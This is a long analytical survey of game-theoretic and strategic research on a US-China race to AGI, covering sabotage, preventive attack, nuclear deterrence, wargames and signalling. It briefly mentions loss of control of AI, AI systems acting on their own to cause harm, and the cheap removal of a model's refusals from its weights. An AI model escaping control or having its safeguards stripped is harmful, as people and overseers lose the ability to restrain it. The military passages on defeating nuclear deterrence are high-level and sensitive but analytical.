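The speed of detection matters for the same reason. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of keeping an AI agreement at 1. Suppose its other quantities are 2 for winning a race, 0 for losing, and a 20% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. If the other side detects cheating quickly, the cheater has about an even chance of winning, and cheating is worth 0.8. If detection is slow and the cheater builds a lead that raises its chance to 80%, cheating is worth 1.28 and the agreement fails.

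In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a game of trust and that racing defeats its own purpose. A state races because it expects superintelligence to make it dominant, but a rival with the same expectation has reason to attack before the race ends. Racing also increases the danger of losing control of the AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that Katzke and Futerman conclude mutual restraint is the only strategically sound course for rational states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

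Their conclusion depends partly on whether the danger comes from one state racing or from two. If c is 10 in the earlier table, and a race between both countries brings a further risk of war, each country's payoff in the bottom right cell might fall from 50 to 25. A country that expected its rival to race would then rather hold back (30 against 25), but it would still race if its rival held back (70 against 60). Game theorists call this chicken. Each country has reason to look committed to racing so that the other will give way, and a well-founded fear of war can therefore produce brinkmanship as well as restraint.

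### When both sides sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a second RAND study, models the United States and China. In the one-shot version, the two countries sabotage each other in equilibrium, although cooperation would give the highest economic growth.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two economies grow at 5% a year. Sabotage lowers the victim's growth by 3 points and the saboteur's by 1. A government that cared only about its own growth would not sabotage its rival. But suppose each government also values its lead, so that its payoff is its own growth plus the gap between the two. If neither sabotages, each scores 5. If only one does, it grows at 4% and its victim at 2%, so the saboteur scores 6 and the victim 0. If both do, each grows at 1% and scores 1. Each government therefore scores higher by sabotaging, whatever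 the other does, and the two economies end up level but much poorer than if neither had.

This result is awkward for MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage, because the states in Root's model carry out the sabotage. Constant mutual sabotage might still slow AI development on both sides, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect mutual deterrence to do, but it would be less peaceful than the world MAIM's supporters describe.

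Root then adds "wonder weapons" produced by AGI, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because Abraham and colleagues found that it could support restraint. The difference may lie in how long the players expect the contest to last. Fear of punishment restrains a state only if it expects its rival to be able to punish it later, and a wonder weapon could end the contest. In Root's last version, growing shared risks, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, could lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

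### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that nuclear deterrence relies on a common assumption that does not hold in a race to AGI, namely that a sufficiently terrible outcome makes everyone careful. The paper compares the race with a nuclear standoff to explain why.

A state considering a nuclear first strike has a chance p of disarming its rival, which would be worth V. If the strike fails, retaliation does damage D. Acting costs I in either case. Waiting preserves the status quo, which Tan values at about zero. The state strikes only if

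p × V − (1 − p) × D − I > 0

so V has to exceed a threshold:

V* = (I + (1 − p) × D) / p

If I is 1 and D is 100, the threshold is about 12 when the chance of disarming the rival, p, is 90%, and 910 when p is 10%. Doubling D raises these thresholds to about 23 and 1,810. A second-strike capability deters by lowering p and raising D.

In the AI race, p is the chance that the first AGI does what its builder intends, V is the value of owning it, and D is the damage if it does not. That damage falls on everyone. If the winner takes the whole prize, the builder can expect

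p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

and a state that stands aside while its rival builds the AGI can expect

−(1 − p) × D

The loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a state compares them. The threshold for building first is simply

V* = I / p

This is about 1.1 when p is 0.9 and 10 when p is 0.1, whether D is 100 or a billion. Tan calls this lack of dependence on D the cancellation effect.

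A state could also compare building AGI with a world in which nobody builds it. The threshold for that comparison is the same as in the nuclear case, about 12 or 910, and is higher than the threshold for building rather than letting another state build. Between these upper and lower thresholds is the suicide region, in which a state builds AGI even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. Suppose V is 50 and p is 0.5. The builder expects −26 and the state that stands aside expects −50, so each wants to be the builder, although both would get zero if neither built. If D doubles, the figures are −76 and −100, so building is still better by 24. A larger D widens the suicide region because it raises the upper threshold and leaves the lower one unchanged.

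Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", an AI accident short of catastrophe, would slow the race. If the accident only persuades governments that D is larger, they have no new reason to stop. They may even hurry, because each may trust its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a government thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85% chance. By its estimate, standing aside adds 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster. With D at 100, that is an expected loss of 5, which is more than the cost of building, so the government would build AGI even if AGI were worth nothing to it. An accident might instead lower everyone's estimate of p. That would raise the threshold for building first, but even a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.1 raises it only from 1.1 to 10.

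### What the cancellation depends on

Tan's result depends most on the assumption that standing aside does not avert the disaster. He supposes that the race has already begun and that a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if the first state does not. The RAND tables have the same feature in the column where country 2 accelerates. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, when each side can still influence the other, whereas he studies the decision to deploy once the race is under way.

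Nothing about this is peculiar to AI. In the nuclear formula waiting is safe, but suppose a state that waits has a probability q of suffering the same damage D from a rival's attack. The threshold becomes

V* = (I + (1 − p − q) × D) / p

With p at 0.1 and q at 0.9, it falls from 910 to 10, and D again makes no difference. This is an extreme case of Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The size of a catastrophe does not deter anyone who thinks the catastrophe is equally likely either way.

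Roussel and colleagues reach a different conclusion by letting a pause reduce the danger. In their model, too, a loss of control ruins everyone, but the chance of it is 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and call the harm from losing control C. For two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize, and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (0.1 on their scale), their formulas imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If one state has a lead large enough to win 88% of the time when both race or both pause, and C is 2, the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it.

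A state gives up less by pausing in this model than it would in practice, because a state that has paused can still win. The 15% comes from surveys of researchers' opinions, and two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. These are reasons to distrust the exact thresholds, but they do not affect the algebra, in which a loss shared by all states affects a state's choice as soon as its own restraint makes disaster less likely.

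Sabotage could make it less likely too. Tan does not model it, but his payoffs are easy to extend. Say that a state which stands aside can stop its rival's project with probability s. Its threshold for building becomes

V* = (I + s × (1 − p) × D) / p

With p at 0.9, an even chance of stopping the rival raises the threshold from 1.1 to 6.7, and certain success raises it to 12, as in the nuclear standoff. But now let the rival be equally good at sabotage. The threshold is then

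V* = I / ((1 − s) × p)

and D has disappeared again. Either project would be equally likely to survive, so standing aside is no safer than building. Sabotage still makes a project less likely to pay off, but with p at 0.9 and an even chance of sabotage the threshold is only 2.2. The shared fear of losing control adds nothing unless one side is better at sabotage than the other. These formulas ignore the cost of sabotage and the chance that it starts a war.

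A loss that falls only on the builder, such as damage from wider attacks by rivals, does not cancel. The builder might also suffer more than others from losing control, for instance if the damage began in its own networks. An extra loss of 20 from losing control raises the threshold from 1.1 to 3.3 when p is 0.9, and from 10 to 190 when p is 0.1.

Tan proposes creating such a loss deliberately by having developers deposit money before deploying an AGI and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to make a builder as cautious as the two countries' joint interest requires, and Tan admits that a deposit this large is impossible for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still help. He also proposes sharing the prize. With p at 0.9 and D at 100, closing the suicide region would require guaranteeing the loser a share of about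 48%.

### Promising not to use a lead

Nobody could force the country that won the race to keep a promise to share. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could convince its rivals of a more modest promise, that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. Rivals who believed this would have less reason to start a preventive war.

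In the game, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader first sends a signal that requires it to give something up. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader obtains its decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, and the rival would lose 100 if the leader dominated it. An aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominating the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. Without useful information about the leader, the rival attacks if it thinks the leader is more than 20% likely to be aggressive.

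The leader might try to prove its restraint by giving up something valuable at the start. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 120, because it would avoid the war and also gain the prize. It will therefore match any sacrifice a restrained leader would make, and the rival learns nothing. Sacrifices work better for threats than for reassurance, because a dangerous government has the most to gain from seeming harmless. Mobilizing troops in a crisis, for example, gives some evidence that a government is willing to fight.

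A promise is more useful if the leader is penalized only for breaking it. If the penalty is 30, an aggressive leader still gains 70 by breaking the promise. If the penalty is 100, it gains nothing, and the rival is safe without having to know which kind of leader it faces. Patell and Guest also find a special case in which an aggressive leader is so afraid of being overtaken that it prefers war now to leaving its advantage unused. It will then refuse to make a promise with a large enough penalty, and the refusal reveals that it is aggressive.

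A large enough penalty is hard to find. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a dominant country has less to fear from the opinion of others. Its leaders can also change, or change their minds once they have the power. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in a country outside US control, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They also discuss weapons that work only in response to an attack, and AI models that refuse to help dominate other countries. But rivals would have to be sure that no secret systems existed, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the more drastic measures today.

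They are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain, which they consider the realistic case. To attack, a rival has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States will use it. If the rival gives each of these a 60% chance, the chance of all three is about 22%, and in the example above it attacks. If reassurance lowers only the chance that the United States will use its advantage, from 60% to 50%, the total falls to 18% and the rival waits. Hendrycks and Khoja treat distrust between states as fixed. Patell and Guest reply that a government can work to reduce it, and on these numbers a small reduction would be enough to prevent a war.

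### What the models cannot show

No one has measured the payoffs in any of these games, and the behaviour of governments so far does not reveal them. Tan notes that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of catastrophe, and considers this consistent with his model. The RAND prisoner's dilemma also predicts this behaviour if governments think c is small, and one would expect the same if they did not believe the warnings.

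Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Suppose instead that country 1 believes c is 30, country 2 believes it is 10, and each knows what the other believes. Country 2 accelerates whatever country 1 does, and country 1, which would have preferred to hold back, accelerates in response. One unconvinced government is therefore enough to start the race, which weakens Roussel and colleagues' case that a moratorium is becoming more likely. Their evidence of growing concern is mostly American polls and researchers' statements, along with some government declarations and new government institutes.

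The value of coming first is just as uncertain. If the country that came second could copy the winner's AI cheaply, A and B would be nearly equal and there would be little reason to race. If coming second were better, both countries in the RAND table would choose the baseline pace even if c were zero. Tan expects his cancellation to hold for any number of countries, while Roussel and colleagues expect the room for a pause to shrink as more countries join.

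All these models treat a state as one calculating person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president also competes with the other party in an election every four years, and may put political advantage ahead of the good of the country. Exercises with human players provide some evidence about how people decide under such pressures. The models also take as given the chance that a strike or sabotage succeeds, which a real government would have to estimate.

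## Preventive attack between nuclear powers

Attacking the AI programme of the United States or China would be extremely dangerous, because either country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Each therefore has to consider what would happen after a strike on the other, as well as the chance that the strike would succeed. Nuclear weapons could also make an attack unnecessary, since a country whose missiles are sure to survive has less to fear from a rival with better AI. The temptation to attack depends partly on whether a large lead in AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

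### When a state would attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine when AGI could tempt a state into war. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that the state expects
- how well different preventive measures would work
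- what those measures would cost
- how certain the state is that its rival will fight it, or make extreme demands, once the rival is stronger

A rough inequality shows how these interact. Let L be the loss from being at the mercy of a dominant rival, h the chance that the rival would abuse its dominance, and e the chance that an attack prevents the rival from becoming dominant. Let N be the loss from a nuclear war and r the chance that the attack starts one. Leaving out smaller costs, the state attacks only if

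e × h × L > r × N

If its leaders think domination would be as bad as nuclear war, L and N cancel out. Suppose they think the attack has a 40% chance of working and the rival has a 50% chance of abusing its lead. They will then attack only if they think the risk of nuclear war is below 20%.

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. According to the passages Clark quotes, the danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, that the change will be rapid, and that whoever builds it first will stay ahead. They must also believe they can use force without starting a ruinous general war.

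The other main finding of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the version that RAND published, is that an attack is more likely when a state already has a monopoly on AGI and wants to keep it. People who debate MAIM mostly worry instead that a country that is behind might sabotage the leader to avoid being dominated. One plausible reason for the finding is that AGI would raise its owner's chance of success and reduce its fear of retaliation, whereas a country that is behind would have to strike a rival that may be about to move out of reach. Governments can resist the temptation to attack to keep a monopoly, however. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to remain the only one.

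*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, gives several reasons to doubt that either country would attack the other's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the programme. It is also hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Data centres are already military targets, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was in a conflict with the United States at the time, and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

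Rendall and his co-authors still think an attack is possible. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The comparison is only partly reassuring. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, but he had aerial photographs of the Soviet missiles. A president worried about a foreign AI project would probably have much worse evidence, and it is not obvious what the equivalent of a blockade would be.

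Poor evidence may make leaders hesitate, but it can also mislead them. Rendall and his co-authors note that, because AI is hard to count, two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger. If one has secretly broken into the other's military networks, both may enter a war expecting to win. Sarah Kreps, writing in the Perry World House collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the speed itself is dangerous because companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Transparency probably affects the risk of preventive attack more than speed does, because a fast race that outsiders could not follow would leave them less time to correct a mistake.

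### China's bomb as a precedent

American officials faced a similar decision in the early 1960s, when China was close to building a nuclear weapon. In July 1963 Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, and Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials in Washington also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents of Taiwan's Nationalist government.

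A 1964 State Department study advised against attacking China's nuclear programme. It argued that bombing would delay the programme by only a few years, that the United States could not be sure it had found every important site, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so they had misjudged which part of the programme was furthest along.

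In some ways this attack should have been easier than one on China's AI programme would be today. China then had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and its nuclear programme depended on a few large plants. An AI programme can keep copies of its model weights, its most valuable product, in many places, so they might survive even if its largest data centres were destroyed.

The case gives less guidance on what a government would do if it thought its survival was at stake, because the officials who decided against bombing China had concluded that a Chinese bomb would change little. A president who expected a rival's superintelligence to end American independence would face a far larger loss.

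A Soviet episode is closer to the current situation between the United States and China. In August 1969, after border fighting between the Soviet Union and China, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear installations. By then China had a small nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union did not attack, though it is hard to know how seriously its leaders had considered it.

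### Whether a lead in AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that one nuclear power's lead in AI could weaken another's deterrent. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to do six things at once: stop the target from launching its missiles on warning of an attack, find and destroy the target's submarines, find and destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its missile silos, intercept whatever survived, and overcome the reluctance of the attacker's own leaders to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks that all six are physically possible and that their enormous cost at the necessary scale has protected deterrence so far.

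Pimpale's argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side pays to neutralize it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country can defeat a missile defence by building more missiles. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large AI lead would get these savings while its rival still paid the old prices. In his example, the leading country's interceptors would then cost $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, so building more interceptors would make sense.

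The example's figures do not match the forecast. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is hundredfold. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor's cost down to $1 million, the same as the missile's cost, and neither side would have an advantage.

Even a tenfold fall in costs looks ambitious on Pimpale's evidence. He examined the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28% to 48% of their spending, and sales and administration another 21% to 22%. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the companies would still have to pay for production, the remaining 31% to 51%. To cut total costs to a tenth, AI would also have to reduce production costs by about two-thirds at one company and four-fifths at the other. Pimpale argues, however, that production includes a lot of engineering work, and that many parts are expensive for reasons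 AI could remove. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although the materials may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings on military equipment, because security clearances and paperwork add so much to its price.

James Fearon, a political scientist, had already argued the opposite in the Perry World House collection. He thinks AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against one. A disarming strike would be extremely complex, nobody could test it in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements, systems cut off from outside networks, and other ways of delivering a warhead. In his view, even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed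 peer.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest target. In certain conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, by day or night and in any weather. Pimpale suggests adding satellites with lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light and can find even stationary submarines within about 200 metres of the surface. But lidar needs a clear sky, so a submarine lying still under cloud should escape both kinds of satellite. Pimpale accepts that satellites would find submarines only occasionally. To track them continuously, the attacker would need underwater drones, which can't yet operate well enough on their own.

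In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) doubt that AI could easily overcome these difficulties. AI may dramatically improve sensors, but physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater.

Finding most of the submarines would not be enough. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only about 60% of the time. Even with a 99% chance for each, at least one submarine would survive about one time in ten. Pimpale says that each submarine can carry and launch hundreds of warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous.

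Mobile launchers on land look more vulnerable. The same radar satellites could search for them, and they are easy to destroy once the attacker knows their exact position. China and Russia have such launchers but the United States, Britain and France do not, so the ability to find them would mainly help an American attacker. Decoys are an obvious defence. If a country has 100 launchers and 900 convincing decoys, an attacker that cannot tell them apart has to hit 1,000 targets. Decoys can be made without much advanced technology, so a country behind in AI might still be able to build them. But they would have to fool AI systems comparing images from many satellites, and outsiders have little evidence on how well they would do.

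### Missile defence

An attacker that could intercept missiles would not need its first strike to be perfect. Pimpale describes tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, much like Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan that the United States abandoned because of its cost. The United States is now pursuing a similar idea in its Golden Dome programme. Such a system might fail against a full attack but still stop the few missiles left after a first strike, which was the worry behind the ABM Treaty.

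Interceptors in low orbit have another disadvantage that Pimpale's price comparison leaves out. They circle the Earth, so most are out of reach when a missile takes off. If one in twenty were close enough, a rival that added one missile to a simultaneous launch would force the defender to put twenty more interceptors in orbit. Even at $100,000 each, these would cost $2 million, twice as much as the missile. The rival could also use weapons that do not pass through space, such as cruise missiles, which is one of the alternatives Fearon has in mind.

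### Disabling warning and command systems

The third approach is to prevent the order to retaliate from being given or received in time. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons can work with 1950s technology and are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to attack. As far as the public knows, only the president can order a launch, so killing the president might delay retaliation until the chain of command was clear.

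Pimpale focuses on the minutes before a strike arrives. He thinks it unlikely that an attacker could hack a warning system outright. But Anthropic's AI model Mythos has found software vulnerabilities, and an attacker might use such flaws to delay a warning or make officials doubt it. Missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could also cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, leaving officials very little time to decide.

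A threatened country could respond by letting more people order a launch, or by building a "dead hand" system that launches automatically unless someone regularly tells it not to. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state might also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in a remote place and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could stop. Deterrence might then hold, as Fearon expects, but Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures would substantially increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

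AI could also make a first strike more acceptable to the country planning it. Pimpale argues that missiles accurate to within a few metres could destroy silos using small warheads and cause little or no fallout. He estimates that such a strike would kill tens of thousands of people, instead of the tens of millions that planners expected during the Cold War. But this estimate applies only if the strike works. A single surviving submarine could retaliate and kill vastly more people, most of them in the attacker's own country.

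### How long a lead would have to last

Besides cheap hardware, Pimpale's attacker would need years to build satellites, drones and interceptors on a vast scale, and it would have to keep its AI advantage throughout. A rival could see much of this happening. If the rival acquired similar AI a year or two later, its own missiles and decoys would become cheaper too, and the cost-exchange ratio would move back in its favour. Wildeford and Delaney put the US lead at six months in 2025, which would be far too short unless AI also sped up construction enormously.

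For AI short of superintelligence, Fearon has the stronger argument. An attacker would need several unproven technologies to work together on first use, while the defender needs only some of its warheads to survive. Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power is harder to judge. Rendall and his co-authors compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, which is a reason to doubt confident predictions on either side.

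If deterrence holds, losing the AI race would be damaging but survivable. Goldstein and Salib point out that America's nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine was not important enough to Americans for a nuclear threat to be believable. A country with AGI might therefore win many proxy wars. If China won the race, the United States might be unable to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea but could still deter an invasion of its own territory. In the earlier inequality, L would then be much smaller than the loss from nuclear war, so a preventive attack would hardly ever be worth the risk.

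This would restrain leaders only if they believed it. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if no such strike is technically possible. Pimpale likewise expects governments to react long before the new weapons are ready. They might build more nuclear weapons, rely more on launching at the first warning, and target each other's satellites and chip supplies. He adds that a country that is behind can usefully sabotage its rival's AI only early on, before the rival has trained the systems it needs. Believing this could be enough to make a worried government act too soon. A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the compute used for military research, but Pimpale sees no reason for the leading country to sign one that benefits only its rival.

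### What role-players have done

Exercises let researchers watch how people reason about a lead that nobody has yet experienced. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants recommended policy to an American president. They first received intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support.

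Participants disagreed about how much risk to take with China, and much of this depended on what they thought being first to AGI would mean. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American AI or hindering China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI had arrived and whether a lead in it would last.

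These disagreements fit Burdette and Demelash's framework well, since people's beliefs about how large a lead was and how long it would last pushed them towards or away from confrontation. But the scenario supplied China's decisions, so the exercise offers no evidence about how Beijing would react to the actions the Americans recommended.

An older game, Intelligence Rising, had players on both sides. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams represented states and two represented technology companies. Each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort without knowing the others' choices, and could keep some of its own secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice. For example, a team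 that finished a radically transformative AI system had to roll to find out whether the system was safe.

In "quite a few" games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing such a system. One typical move was a joint cyber operation by China and the Chinese company Tencent, either to halt research at Alphabet, Google's parent company, or to steal the result. Some conflicts became military. Players often tried to negotiate near the end of a game but usually failed to reach a satisfactory agreement in the time left, and when they did agree, one side often broke the deal. Over the years, the facilitators became much more worried about war. They also came to think that a good outcome depends on an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states.

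The attacks came from the side that was behind, whereas Burdette and Demelash think a country protecting a monopoly is more likely to attack. The game's rules may explain part of the difference. Teams had victory conditions, and a losing team close to the final turn had little to gain from waiting, while a real government that attacked a nuclear power would have to live with the consequences. Several teams also often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn, so there may have been few lasting monopolies to defend.

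The evidence has other weaknesses, most of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' moves, and then interpreted what had happened. They completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, including everyone at the five games held at conferences. "Quite a few" is not a sound basis for estimating the probability that China or the United States would attack.

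Role-play is better for discovering what people forget to prepare for. In Two Moonshots, participants had to judge technical claims about AGI during a crisis, and a government can build that expertise beforehand. Intelligence Rising suggests that negotiations should start well before anyone is close to building AGI. Both lessons would still be useful even if the attacks in the games turned out to be unrealistic.

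### Alternatives to threatening attack

Mueller describes three ways a country can avert an attack on its AGI projects. It can protect them so that an attack is likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by offering transparency or sharing technology. The Rideout strategy and Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, both alternatives to MAIM, combine these approaches differently.

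Rideout, by Frelinger and Mueller, is meant to work whatever course AI development takes. It aims to avoid a strategic disaster and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race to AGI. Making American data centres and supply chains more resilient lowers a rival's chance of destroying them. In the earlier example, a rival that gave its attack a 40% chance of working would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 20%. If resilience halved the attack's chance of success, the rival would accept a risk of at most 10%.

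The plan's countermeasures against an adversary's AI-enabled forces would make America less tempted to attack. If American leaders are confident that they can cope with being second, they expect to lose less by letting a rival continue. If they expected to lose half as much, they would accept only half the risk of war to stop the rival. Their confidence is reasonable only if the rival's lead is small enough, or grows slowly enough, for the countermeasures to arrive in time.

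Mazarr proposes combining resilience with reassurance, intelligence-gathering and enough investment to keep up. The United States would turn its promise not to attack into formal doctrine, and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities so that China had less reason to fear subjugation. He doesn't expect promises alone to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. Resilience would include disaster recovery and training for the public, because Mazarr expects the main dangers to be a growing series of separate incidents, such as terrorist attacks or harm caused by AI systems acting on their own. Striking a rival's data centres would not prevent most of these incidents.

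Parts of this plan conflict. Mazarr wants each country to know as much as possible about the other's AI, but he also suggests that countries hide and disperse their own AI facilities, which would leave rivals guessing more. Rivals may also mistake investment intended only to keep up for an attempt to get ahead. Dispersing data centres without hiding them would avoid some of this trouble, since they would be hard to destroy but rivals could still monitor them. Clark quotes a similar recommendation from Burdette and Demelash, who favour dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if AGI depends on very large amounts of compute.

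If AI progress is gradual and uneven, as Mazarr expects, no country will gain a comprehensive lead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes two views on whether an early lead in AGI would last. On one view, it tends to erode because rivals can invest and imitate. On the other, AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let the leader entrench its position permanently. Espionage could shorten a lead further. If leads erode, a country that is behind gains little by attacking that it could not gain more safely by waiting. If leads last, resilience gives that country more time, but it still needs a way to catch up or a nuclear deterrent that the leader cannot defeat.

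It also matters whose AI projects are resilient. Rideout concentrates on protecting American ones, which helps if China is tempted to attack. But if the United States gets AGI first and Burdette and Demelash are right about monopolies, China's projects would be at risk, and their resilience would do more to restrain Washington. Mazarr's version covers this case better because he wants both countries to be able to survive an attack, though many American officials would struggle to welcome defences that make a rival's AI programme harder to stop.

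## Signals and automated decisions in a crisis

Resilience, like any other deterrent, deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. During the Cold War, governments paraded missiles through their capitals, tested warheads, and let rivals count their silos by satellite. Governments have much less to show when their strength lies in AI.

### Why AI strength is hard to display

A data centre looks the same from above whether it runs a weak model or a strong one, and a drone looks the same after a software update. The surest way to prove a cyber capability is to use it or describe it, but the rival can then repair the flaw it depends on. AI may ease this problem for some states by finding more flaws. Revealing one flaw gives up half the arsenal of a country that knows of only two, but 1% of the arsenal of a country whose AI has found a hundred. The second country can therefore give a demonstration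 that would be too great a loss for the first, though this would prove only that it can break into computers.

Developers publish their models' scores on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning. These scores are a poor guide to how a model will perform in war, where its sensors may be damaged and an enemy may feed it false data. Much also depends on how well an armed force uses a technology, as Horowitz's example of the aircraft carrier suggests.

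The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 how this kind of uncertainty can lead rational governments into war. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think state A would win 60% of the time, A expects 50 from war and B expects 30, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70. Now suppose each state is very confident in its own secret AI, so A thinks it has a 75% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60%. A will not accept less than 65 and B will not accept less than 50. Those demands add up to 115, so no division of a province worth 100 can satisfy both.

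The two states could avoid this by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to mislead the other. The stronger one may hide its best systems to keep them effective, while the weaker one may claim to have systems it doesn't. Because each knows this, it discounts what the other says.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment that comes close to testing the problem. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power. The organizers randomly divided them into two groups, and only one group knew how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and government. Everything else was the same, including the rival's scripted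 moves, which became steadily more violent.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and over 60% of the players in each combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. But the players who did not know the rival's AI strength worried about it. They sought more diplomatic contact and wanted more surveillance to find out, although some feared that the surveillance would look hostile. CSIS concluded that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely only after fighting has begun.

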